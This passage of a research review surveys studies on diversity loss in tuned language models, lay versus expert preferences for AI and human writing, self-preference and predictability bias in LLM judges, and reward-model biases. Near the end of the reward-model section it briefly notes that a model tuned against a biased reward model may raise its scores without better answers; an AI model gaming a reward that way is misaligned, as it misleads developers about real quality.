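Asking for probabilities helped in three cases and hurt in one. But the original verbalized sampling prompt, which puts the instructions in the system prompt, did worse with both models than a plain request in the user's prompt, so the researchers left the method out of their main experiments. Their test measured coverage of known answers, so it does not show whether probabilities help with poems or stories.

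Plain lists may do well because, unlike separate calls, they keep earlier answers in context, so the model can avoid repeating them.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used the multi-turn version to write test scenarios for AI agents that operate computers. When each scenario was generated separately instead, the scenarios were more repetitive, and Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose by 0.14. The most capable models benefited most from the multi-turn version, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But because the scenarios it was compared with were generated separately, the test doesn't isolate the effect of asking for probabilities.

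The largest of these studies concerns characters' names. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, three directly prompted stories all began "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished". Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied such repetition in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

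$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters.

Their method has the model write a story with placeholders for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities, and a program picks one set. This reduced repetition by 89 percent on average. When the program also kept a running count of names and favored less common ones, the reduction reached 95 percent, with the average chance of a shared name falling from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. The names remained nearly as realistic as before, judging by how many appeared in civil registries.

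The 89 percent figure reflects the whole procedure, including the separate step for choosing names, so it can't be attributed to the prompt alone. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also point out that verbalized sampling doesn't carry information from one request to the next, so a model can offer five different names each time and still include "Elara" in every set. Banning the most common names didn't solve the problem either, because models then overused other names.

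### Why the prompt's success doesn't implicate raters

Asking for different answers would increase variety even in a model with no mode collapse. If a model tells three jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, two separate requests produce the same joke 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), while a list of two different jokes has no repeats. Greater diversity after such a request therefore isn't evidence of a particular flaw in training.

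The large gains suggest that the tuned model can still produce many alternatives and that tuning mainly changed which one it gives first. Raters' bias is one of several possible causes of that change. The proof assumes a collapsed model and never uses $\alpha$, the strength of raters' bias, so it would hold equally well if narrow training examples or a weak KL penalty had caused the collapse. In the Tülu models, supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers, accounted for 24.6 of the 34.6 points of diversity lost under direct prompting.

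Researchers also study mode collapse in training that uses no human ratings. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures the chance that two correct solutions use different methods after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A prompt that drew more methods from such a model would be useful, but rater preferences could hardly explain the model's lack of variety. To connect the prompt's success to raters, researchers would have to show that it helps more when the preference data contain a stronger typicality bias, and no known study has tested this.

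## Lay and expert readers comparing human and AI writing

Most of the ratings so far came from crowdworkers and hired annotators, few of whom specialized in the kind of text they judged. If trained readers respond differently to typical text, how much a preference dataset favors predictable text depends partly on whom its developers hired. Comparisons of human and AI writing offer some evidence on whether trained readers differ, but only one large study gave the same texts to both lay and expert readers.

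### Poems that made sense

In 2024, Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five it wrote for each poet and paired them with five of the real poet's lesser-known poems. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read the ten poems for one poet and tried to identify the AI poems. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions about AI authorship in Amazon reviews, cites their accuracy as 46.6 percent.

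Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. With more than 16,000 judgments, a shortfall of 3.4 points is unlikely to be chance, so people probably followed a misleading rule. They wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI ones, and the poem they most often mistook for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript".

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, found that ChatGPT had used almost nothing but regular meters, four-line stanzas and simple rhyme schemes. (One "imitation" of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.) Readers would have done better to label as AI-written every poem with those stanzas and rhymes, every couplet and every Shakespearean sonnet, a rule that would have been correct about 88 percent of the time.

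In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher on average. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found these poems more straightforward, which is an example of processing fluency. Of their participants, 90.4 percent read poetry a few times a year or less.

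Davis reports that this experiment used only ten of the 100 poems, five by people and five by ChatGPT. As in the min-p studies, adding raters can't make up for having so few texts, so the ratings are weaker evidence than readers might expect from so many raters.

Ease of reading also differs from typicality. ChatGPT's regular rhymes and easy vocabulary probably made its poems more predictable, but four of the five real Chaucer poems in the collection were in Middle English, which modern readers find hard even when the poem is conventional. Davis suggests that poets with a wider audience, such as Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker, might have done better against ChatGPT. If so, readers may have preferred accessible poems to difficult ones, whoever wrote them.

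### The same excerpts for two kinds of reader

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared experts and general readers. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific.

The experts first wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, with three writers per author. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the content to cover. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete books, leaving out the passage that the writers and models had to recreate.

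Readers then had to choose between a human and an AI excerpt with the same content, both unlabeled. For quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt that imitated its style more closely. Experts never judged their own work. The table gives the published odds ratios and the share of choices that went to the AI. The shares for prompted models are averages over the three models.

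| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the shares because of how the researchers defined them. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, they choose the human one with probability $1-p$. The ratio of the two odds is

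$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

When $p$ is 0.74, experts choose the AI about 2.9 times as often as they reject it, and squaring that ratio gives roughly 8. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the AI about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine.

When judging quality, experts clearly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, while general readers leaned toward the AI excerpts. Fine-tuning the models shifted both groups toward the AI excerpts, but general readers still favored them more than experts did. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning.

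The general readers' preference for the AI was broad but weak. Agreement among them on the quality of prompted text was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 among experts. A 57 percent share for the AI can come from many readers who each lean only slightly toward it, or who choose almost at random.

The experts' 58 percent preference for fine-tuned excerpts on quality is the least certain of the main results. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 52 to 64 percent, accounts for differences between readers but not for chance variation in the AI output, since there was only one AI excerpt per author. The researchers also helped the fine-tuned excerpts by regenerating any that copied the original or left out content, then having GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward wording and inconsistencies.

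*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases with prompted models, and AI writing in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which exaggerates any preference in the individual judgments. If each expert independently chooses the human excerpt 73 percent of the time, the majority will choose it about 82 percent of the time.

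Both papers compare AI writing with writing by people imitating someone else. The researchers excluded the famous authors' own passages because readers might have recognized them or found them online. The results therefore show that readers liked the AI's imitations, but not that they would prefer them to the originals or to stories the MFA writers had written in their own voices.

### One excerpt for each author

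Readers judged the fine-tuned AI's writing closer in style for 29 of the 30 authors and better written for 28. How often they preferred it varied widely by author.

| Author imitated | AI chosen for style | AI chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Roxane Gay | 98% | 71% |
| Marilynne Robinson | 94% | 91% |
| Kazuo Ishiguro | 94% | 49% |
| Cheryl Strayed | 91% | 92% |
| Annie Ernaux | 51% | 55% |
| Tony Tulathimutte | 18% | 55% |

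Chakrabarty and colleagues take Tulathimutte's result as a sign that some unusual voices are hard to imitate. Tulathimutte had also published only two books, so his model had the least training text. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, since the amount of text had almost no relation to success across the 30 authors. But the 18 percent figure comes from one AI excerpt compared with three human ones, and another sample from the same model might have done better.

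General readers made 63 of the 72 choices for each author, so the spread mainly reflects their judgments and can't show which authors' styles the experts found hardest to imitate.

A close imitation need not seem better written. For the Ishiguro excerpt, readers nearly always thought the AI's writing was closer to his style, but they split evenly on quality. After fine-tuning, the correlation between style and quality judgments fell from 0.64 to 0.39 among experts, but only from 0.52 to 0.45 among general readers.

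### What the experts had disliked

GPT-4o wrote both prompted and fine-tuned excerpts, so it offers the fairest test of fine-tuning's effect. Experts preferred its prompted excerpts for quality 19 percent of the time (across all 50 authors) and its fine-tuned excerpts 58 percent of the time (across only 30). The model could produce prose they liked, so they evidently objected to its usual way of writing rather than to machine-written text in general.

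Experts rejected some prompted models more often than others. They chose Claude's excerpts for quality 43 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 33 to 54 percent, which includes an even split. All three models are now old, so the experts' low opinion of prompted AI may not apply to current models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that typical AI phrasing explains the reversal. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from prompted models and 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. In comparisons involving prompted models, experts were less likely to choose excerpts with high detection scores.

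The result for detectability adds little to the main finding. Pangram scored most human excerpts near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts near 1, so its score mostly shows whether a human or an AI wrote the text. The estimated effect of detectability on experts' quality choices is −2.01 in log-odds, nearly the same as the −2.02 for AI authorship. Fine-tuning left so few detectable excerpts that the study could hardly measure the relationship.

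Cliché counts are more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently decided which counted. With prompted models, the share of words in clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between detection scores and experts' choices. Adding the study's other measures of style raised this to 25.4 percent. The rest is unexplained and could involve problems that are harder to count, such as mixed metaphors or too much exposition.

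The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's analysis, lay judges often praised writing for its flow and clarity or for being "easier to follow", while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images. This fits Porter and Machery's explanation of their poetry results, but the evidence is indirect because people's stated reasons may not be what drove their choices.

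### Why the reversal doesn't measure typicality

The experts' dislike of clichés, which are overused phrases, suggests the opposite of typicality bias but doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't measure how probable the excerpts were under a base model or vary typicality while holding quality constant, and an excerpt can be highly predictable without containing a cliché.

A model fine-tuned on Roxane Gay's books learns to write text typical of Gay, which may be less typical of English prose in general. It also learns her vocabulary, pacing and level of detail. Any of these changes could have led readers to prefer its writing. Sampling is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers used temperature 1.0 for every AI excerpt.

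General readers' preference for GPT-4o on quality rose from 62 to 70 percent when its writing became less clichéd. If they simply preferred the most conventional text, it should have fallen. This counts against a strong version of the typicality explanation, but readers could still have a mild bias toward typical text that other improvements outweighed.

### What readers believe about the author

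Readers can judge the same text differently depending on who they believe wrote it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet and one in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 rewrite the book's plain opening version in the same 30 styles.

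In the study, 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels.

| Labels | AI passage chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

The passages were the same in every condition, so the labels account for the 13.7-point difference between the last two rows. Correct labels turned a small preference for the AI into no clear preference. Similarly, participants in the poetry study rated poems higher when they thought a person had written them, whether or not that was true.

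The label effect might be larger or smaller in ordinary ratings. The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some participants may have deferred to a famous author instead of favoring people over machines. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges. Participants also judged how well a passage fit a style, not how good it was.

Readers can still guess which text is AI-written when the labels are removed. An expert who notices a stock phrase in a prompted excerpt may choose the other excerpt because the phrase is bad or because it suggests that a machine wrote the text. Fine-tuning removes the phrase, and with it both reasons, so the copyrighted-books study can't separate them. Correct labels moved choices by 7.5 points in the Queneau study, while experts' preference for GPT-4o rose by 39 points after fine-tuning. Beliefs about who wrote the text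 could explain the whole rise only if they affected experts much more strongly than the labels affected readers in the Queneau study.

Experts may be more sensitive to authorship. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred AI excerpts, many lost confidence in their taste, and some questioned what good writing was.

However, writing well and recognizing AI text are different skills. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarizes research showing that training raises ordinary readers' accuracy only to about 55 percent, while people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI nonfiction with high accuracy. An annotator with no literary training but years of chatbot use might therefore recognize and dislike phrases that still seem fresh to a poet.

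### Where the studies disagree

General readers prefer AI writing in some comparisons but not others. In a blind New York Times quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support of their findings, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), avid fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts and favored the human ones overall, though they often found the AI versions readable and sometimes preferred them. They had trouble telling which was which, so recognizing the AI translations probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

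The length of the excerpts may help explain the disagreement. A smooth, predictable style could be pleasant for one page and dull after 30, just as people's liking for simple things rises and then falls with repeated exposure. But the study also used keener readers and a different task, translation, which starts from an existing book. Finding out whether length matters would require a test with short and long excerpts from the same translations.

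Experts' judgments vary even more. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyzed ratings from five datasets of short fiction and film synopses and, for four of them, reported how often readers preferred the AI text.

| Raters | Human writers | AI systems | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | BART-large, fine-tuned | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
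| Literary critics and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The preference for AI falls as the raters become more expert, but the human writers also become more accomplished, so business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. The copyrighted-books study is better evidence that expertise matters, because both groups read the same excerpts. The experts in that study also favored AI far more than these critics did, at least after fine-tuning.

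Marco and colleagues measured predictability using log-likelihoods from a small Llama model that was instruction-tuned, not a base model. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer from 17 features, then grouped readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion. Predictability mattered about equally in both groups.

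A feature's importance score measures how much it helps predict a reader's choices, whether the reader likes or dislikes the feature. Two readers with opposite tastes could therefore get the same score, so the scores don't establish that lay and expert readers share a liking for predictable text.

Experts strongly preferred the *New Yorker* stories, which were less predictable than most of the AI stories. In the literature students' dataset, by contrast, the human stories tended to share a group of features that included higher predictability, and the students usually preferred those stories. Both groups may simply have chosen the better stories, regardless of how predictable they were.

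## Whether reward models and model judges favor predictable text

Many of the scores in this field come from models instead of people. GPT-4.1 mini compared the Olmo 3 stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the poems written with verbalized sampling, and reward models score answers during preference tuning. If these models favor predictable text, they could strengthen a bias that human raters already have or introduce a new one.

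### Judges and text they find easy to predict

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) provided the first direct evidence. The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Eight of the models in the collection, including GPT-4, judged pairs of these answers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

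They began with self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5 percent) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.4 percent) when they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the largest bias among the eight models. Three weaker models had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

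This measure can make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly one time in ten. People then prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, 9 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with people in half of those 18 pairs and in 81 of the remaining 82, so its measured bias would be 0.49. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer 88 percent of the time, so human mistakes could account for much of the 0.52.

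Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether familiarity explains self-preference. They computed each answer's perplexity under the judge, a tuned model rather than a base model, and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, largely regardless of whether the judge had written one of the answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were also more sensitive to perplexity than people. On average, every judge assigned lower perplexity to its own answers, so a preference for low perplexity would produce self-preference even in a judge that couldn't recognize its own work.

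The paper plots the perplexity results as curves without giving a single effect size. The researchers couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because they had no access to its perplexities. The paper also doesn't report controlling for length, although longer answers tend to have lower per-token perplexity and judges often favor them. If better answers tend to have lower perplexity, random errors by human raters will flatten the human curve and make a more consistent judge look oversensitive to perplexity when it is only responding to quality.

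### Familiarity, recognition and error

Later studies suggest that perplexity is at most part of the explanation for self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio for these answers, which is 1 when there is no bias, was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions. This is an imperfect control because perplexity still varies within the group. But the ratio on programming problems rose to 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

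In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored the same text higher when a label attributed it to them than when the label named another model. On one criterion the difference was about 0.6 points, regardless of who actually wrote the text. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the words were identical.

Judges can also have preferences that perplexity doesn't capture. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

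Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models didn't show less self-preference and sometimes showed more.

A model judge may prefer its own outputs because it overlooks the kinds of fault it tends to make, rather than because the text is familiar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic. The model's chart was too cluttered to communicate well, while an Epoch designer's was simple. A model that doesn't recognize clutter as a fault could produce such a chart and also give it a high grade.

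Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, would class that as an error, since the judge has misjudged quality. They reserve "bias" for verdicts that change with irrelevant features while quality stays the same. Their benchmark tests for 12 such biases, including length, confident tone and position, but not for a preference for predictable text. The literature review in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that tasks with checkable answers can help separate bias from real differences in quality.

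### A judge's ratings of human and AI stories

Stories have no checkable answers, so model judges' ratings of them are usually compared with human ratings. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 stories by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a model judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them.

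People rated the AI stories significantly higher on two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated them higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six. Averaged over all 11, the judge rated the AI stories 0.40 points higher, and people rated them 0.14 points higher.

On some qualities, the model judge and people disagreed less than a count of significant results suggests. For creativity, the judge favored the AI stories by 0.10 points and people favored them by 0.11, but only the judge's difference was significant, because its scores hardly varied. The two did differ on novelty, where the judge favored the AI stories by 0.70 points and people by 0.15.

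The judge's scores on every quality fell as the story's perplexity under the judge rose. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty, where one might expect the opposite. But AI stories received nearly perfect scores, and AI text is often easier for a model to predict, so the difference between human and AI stories could produce these correlations even if predictability had no effect within either group. People also rated less predictable stories slightly lower. The strongest correlation, measured under a Llama 3 base model, was −0.23.

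Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference a self-preference bias, but the AI stories came from five models, so it looks more like a preference for AI writing in general. They tested only one judge, and the human and AI stories were written from different prompts.

### Following writers and judges through training

The preferences of a fully trained model judge don't show which part of its training produced them. To investigate this, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested seven checkpoints both as writers and as judges. Four came from OLMo 2 (the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning) and three from Zephyr, a family built on Mistral 7B (base, supervised fine-tuning and DPO). All have about 7 billion parameters.

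Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers dropped 11 empty outputs, leaving 1,389 stories. They measured each story's surprise as its average negative log-likelihood per token under a base model, so a lower score means more typical text.

The researchers' first attempt at this measurement made short stories look unusual, because the opening tokens of any text are hard to predict. One OLMo 2 story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token. They therefore put the writing prompt before every story and averaged over only the story's tokens.

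Training made the writing more predictable in both families. OLMo 2's stories, measured with Zephyr's base model, averaged 1.92 nats of surprise per token before tuning and 7.0 to 9.2 percent less at the later stages. Zephyr's stories, measured with OLMo 2's base model, started at 2.11 nats and fell by 24 to 25 percent, which lowers perplexity from about 8 to 5. Nearly all of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which is also the stage where Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety.

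### How the judges were measured

The researchers showed each judge two stories followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The more creative response is Response", then compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They used this method instead of asking for a written verdict because base models don't reliably follow instructions. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. In a second version, they asked for the better story.

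Each judge compared 200 pairs by the other family. The researchers then fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the judge's probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$. The coefficient $b$ measures how the choice changes with predictability when length is held fixed. A negative $b$ means that the judge leans toward the more predictable story.

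Before interpreting $b$, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could recognize a story. They paired 60 stories with copies whose words were shuffled, and required each judge to prefer the intact story at least 80 percent of the time. In the table, "lean" is $-b$ in percentage points per nat, so a positive value means the judge favors predictable stories. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

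| Judge | Lean, asked for "better" | Lean, asked for "more creative" | Intact story chosen, "better" | Intact story chosen, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 5.7 (1 to 12) | 9.6 (2 to 18) | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 fine-tuned | 4.8 (−1 to 11) | 5.8 (−3 to 16) | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 DPO | 6.4 (−3 to 16) | 5.1 (−7 to 19) | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 final | 6.9 (−3 to 18) | 5.4 (−8 to 21) | 98% | 48% |
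| Zephyr base | −2.4 (−6 to 1) | −4.0 (−10 to 1) | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −2.3 (−8 to 2) | −5.2 (−11 to 0) | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −7.6 (−20 to 3) | −12.0 (−24 to −3) | 98% | 40% |

All seven judges passed the check when asked to choose the better story. OLMo 2's lean rose from 5.7 percentage points per nat in the base model to 6.9 in the final model. The stories in an average pair differed by only 0.40 nats, so this increase shifts the judge's choices by about half a percentage point. No trained judge's estimated lean grew by as much as one point on an average pair, and the estimate for Zephyr's DPO judge fell.

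With ten prompts, the study could have missed a moderate change. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the growth was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps in predictability. The base OLMo 2 judge's lean was about 2.3 points on an average pair, so the data don't rule out that training doubled it. The researchers calculated this bound after seeing the main results, and intervals based on so few prompts can be too narrow.

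Length mattered much more. When asked to pick the better story, Zephyr's DPO judge favored a story twice as long as the other by about 12 points, while the final OLMo 2 judge penalized it by about 11. Both effects were more than twice as large as in the corresponding base models.

### The question that stopped working

Both base models passed the check when asked for the more creative story, but every trained judge failed. OLMo 2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so their results were close to chance. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense, which would be the opposite of preferring predictable text.

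The program misworded the other question as "The more better response is Response". The researchers repeated the check with correct grammar on the two fine-tuned judges, and both still passed. But under "better", no judge reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt, and success rates were only 50 to 70 percent. The judges are therefore weak, and stronger ones may respond differently to the word "creative".

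### A confound that remained

Every pair in the main experiment contained stories from two training stages. Trained models wrote more predictable stories, so a judge that favored the later stage for any reason would seem to favor predictability. A growing preference for late-stage stories could also hide a growing dislike of predictable ones, or the reverse. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression for longer stories, the final OLMo 2 judge went from slightly favoring predictable stories under "better" to slightly disfavoring them. They therefore draw no conclusion about which way the judges lean.

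A cleaner test would use stories from one model at one stage that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final model in three ways:

- They asked for a story with a probability below 10 percent, much like one version of verbalized sampling. The stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones.
- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which added 0.77 nats of surprise per token. In one of the four pairs they checked, the new story contradicted itself about whether a river still existed.
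- They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ, which gave a gap of 0.18 nats. Of the four less predictable stories they checked, two scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence.

The last two methods failed a quality standard that the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers never showed these pairs to a judge. When they read the pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight, so a judge with the same preference might have been correctly picking the better story.

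### A lean already present in the base model

The checkpoint study is consistent with the earlier finding that judges favor text they find easy to predict. Wataoka and colleagues measured how strong this tendency was in finished judges, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training had changed it. Both findings fit the estimates for OLMo 2, whose final judge favored predictable stories about as much as its base model did. Researchers who tested only the final judge could easily have attributed the tendency to preference tuning.

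Pretraining could plausibly lead a judge to favor predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text may come from subjects that were rare in the judge's training data and that it doesn't fully understand. But Zephyr's base model didn't favor predictable stories, so pretraining doesn't always produce a preference that this test can detect.

The two studies also measured different kinds of predictability. Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity under the tuned judge, while the checkpoint study used base models, which don't learn a chatbot's style in the same way. Stories from the DPO stage were 0.57 nats per token easier to predict for OLMo 2's final model than for its base model, while the base model's stories were 0.43 harder. A judge could therefore prefer its own family's tuned style without this showing in the regression. The checkpoint study also doesn't test self-preference,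 because its judges were never given stories by their own family.

If a reward model used for preference tuning favors predictable text, that preference may come from the people who rated its training data or from the language model it was built on.

### Reward models and the styles of particular models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favor text in the style of particular language models. They used five reward models to score 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real user requests. They then computed how likely each answer was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

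An answer can be likely under one model because it matches that model's style or because its wording is common everywhere. To isolate style, the researchers subtracted the median for the other models:

$$\Delta_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_m$ is the log-likelihood of answer $y$ under model $m$, divided by the number of bytes in $y$ because the models split text into tokens differently. If $s_m$ is −0.50 for one Llama model and the median for the other nine is −0.60, then $\Delta_m$ is 0.10, and the answer is closer to that model's style than to the others'.

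Averaged over the ten language models, the absolute correlation between $\Delta_m$ and reward was 0.08 to 0.12 for the five reward models, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in how they ranked answers. For some language models, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which accounts for 4 to 16 percent. Reward models thus scored text higher when it was in some models' styles and lower when it was in others'.

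The subtraction removes whatever the ten models agree on, so this isn't a test of typicality bias. An answer full of clichés has a $\Delta_m$ of zero if it is equally predictable under every model, so a reward model could strongly favor such answers without affecting the result. The correlations also don't control for answer quality, and some models' styles may go with better answers. Still, Fein and colleagues point to a practical risk. If a developer tunes a model with a reward model that favors that model's style, scores may rise without any improvement in the answers.

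### How image reward models pick up raters' tastes

Among studies of reward models, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) comes closest to tracing a preference back to human raters. The researchers had 47 people rank sets of four face images and then rate each face's attractiveness, familiarity and trustworthiness. They told the participants that all the images were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs largely removed differences in image quality.

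Participants ranked faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked to judge by aesthetic preference. However, attractive faces aren't necessarily typical, and faces that participants rated as more familiar were not significantly more likely to rank higher.

The bias was large enough to affect a leaderboard. The researchers used the rankings to simulate Elo ratings, the chess scoring system that many AI leaderboards use. When attractive AI faces were compared with less attractive photographs, the AI faces scored 124 points higher, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, they scored only 12 points higher, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

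Mannering and colleagues looked for the same preference in reward models by editing 40 features of 100 faces one at a time, producing 16,000 images. In four of five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature did, at 0.49 to 0.68. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. Its developers had asked raters to consider accuracy and fidelity, with less emphasis on personal taste.

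As controls, the researchers used two scoring models that hadn't been trained on human preferences, and attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest features for either. One of them, CLIP, is the starting point for several of the preference models, so the bias more likely comes from human ratings than from the underlying model. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers didn't train a reward model on ratings with the attractiveness bias removed. Most studies of text judges don't include a comparison with models that weren't trained on human preferences.

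They tested what happens when a reward model guides image generation. They asked PixArt-α, an image model, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its output to raise its score from one of the biased reward models. The average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by a separate classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

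## Experiments that separate quality from typicality

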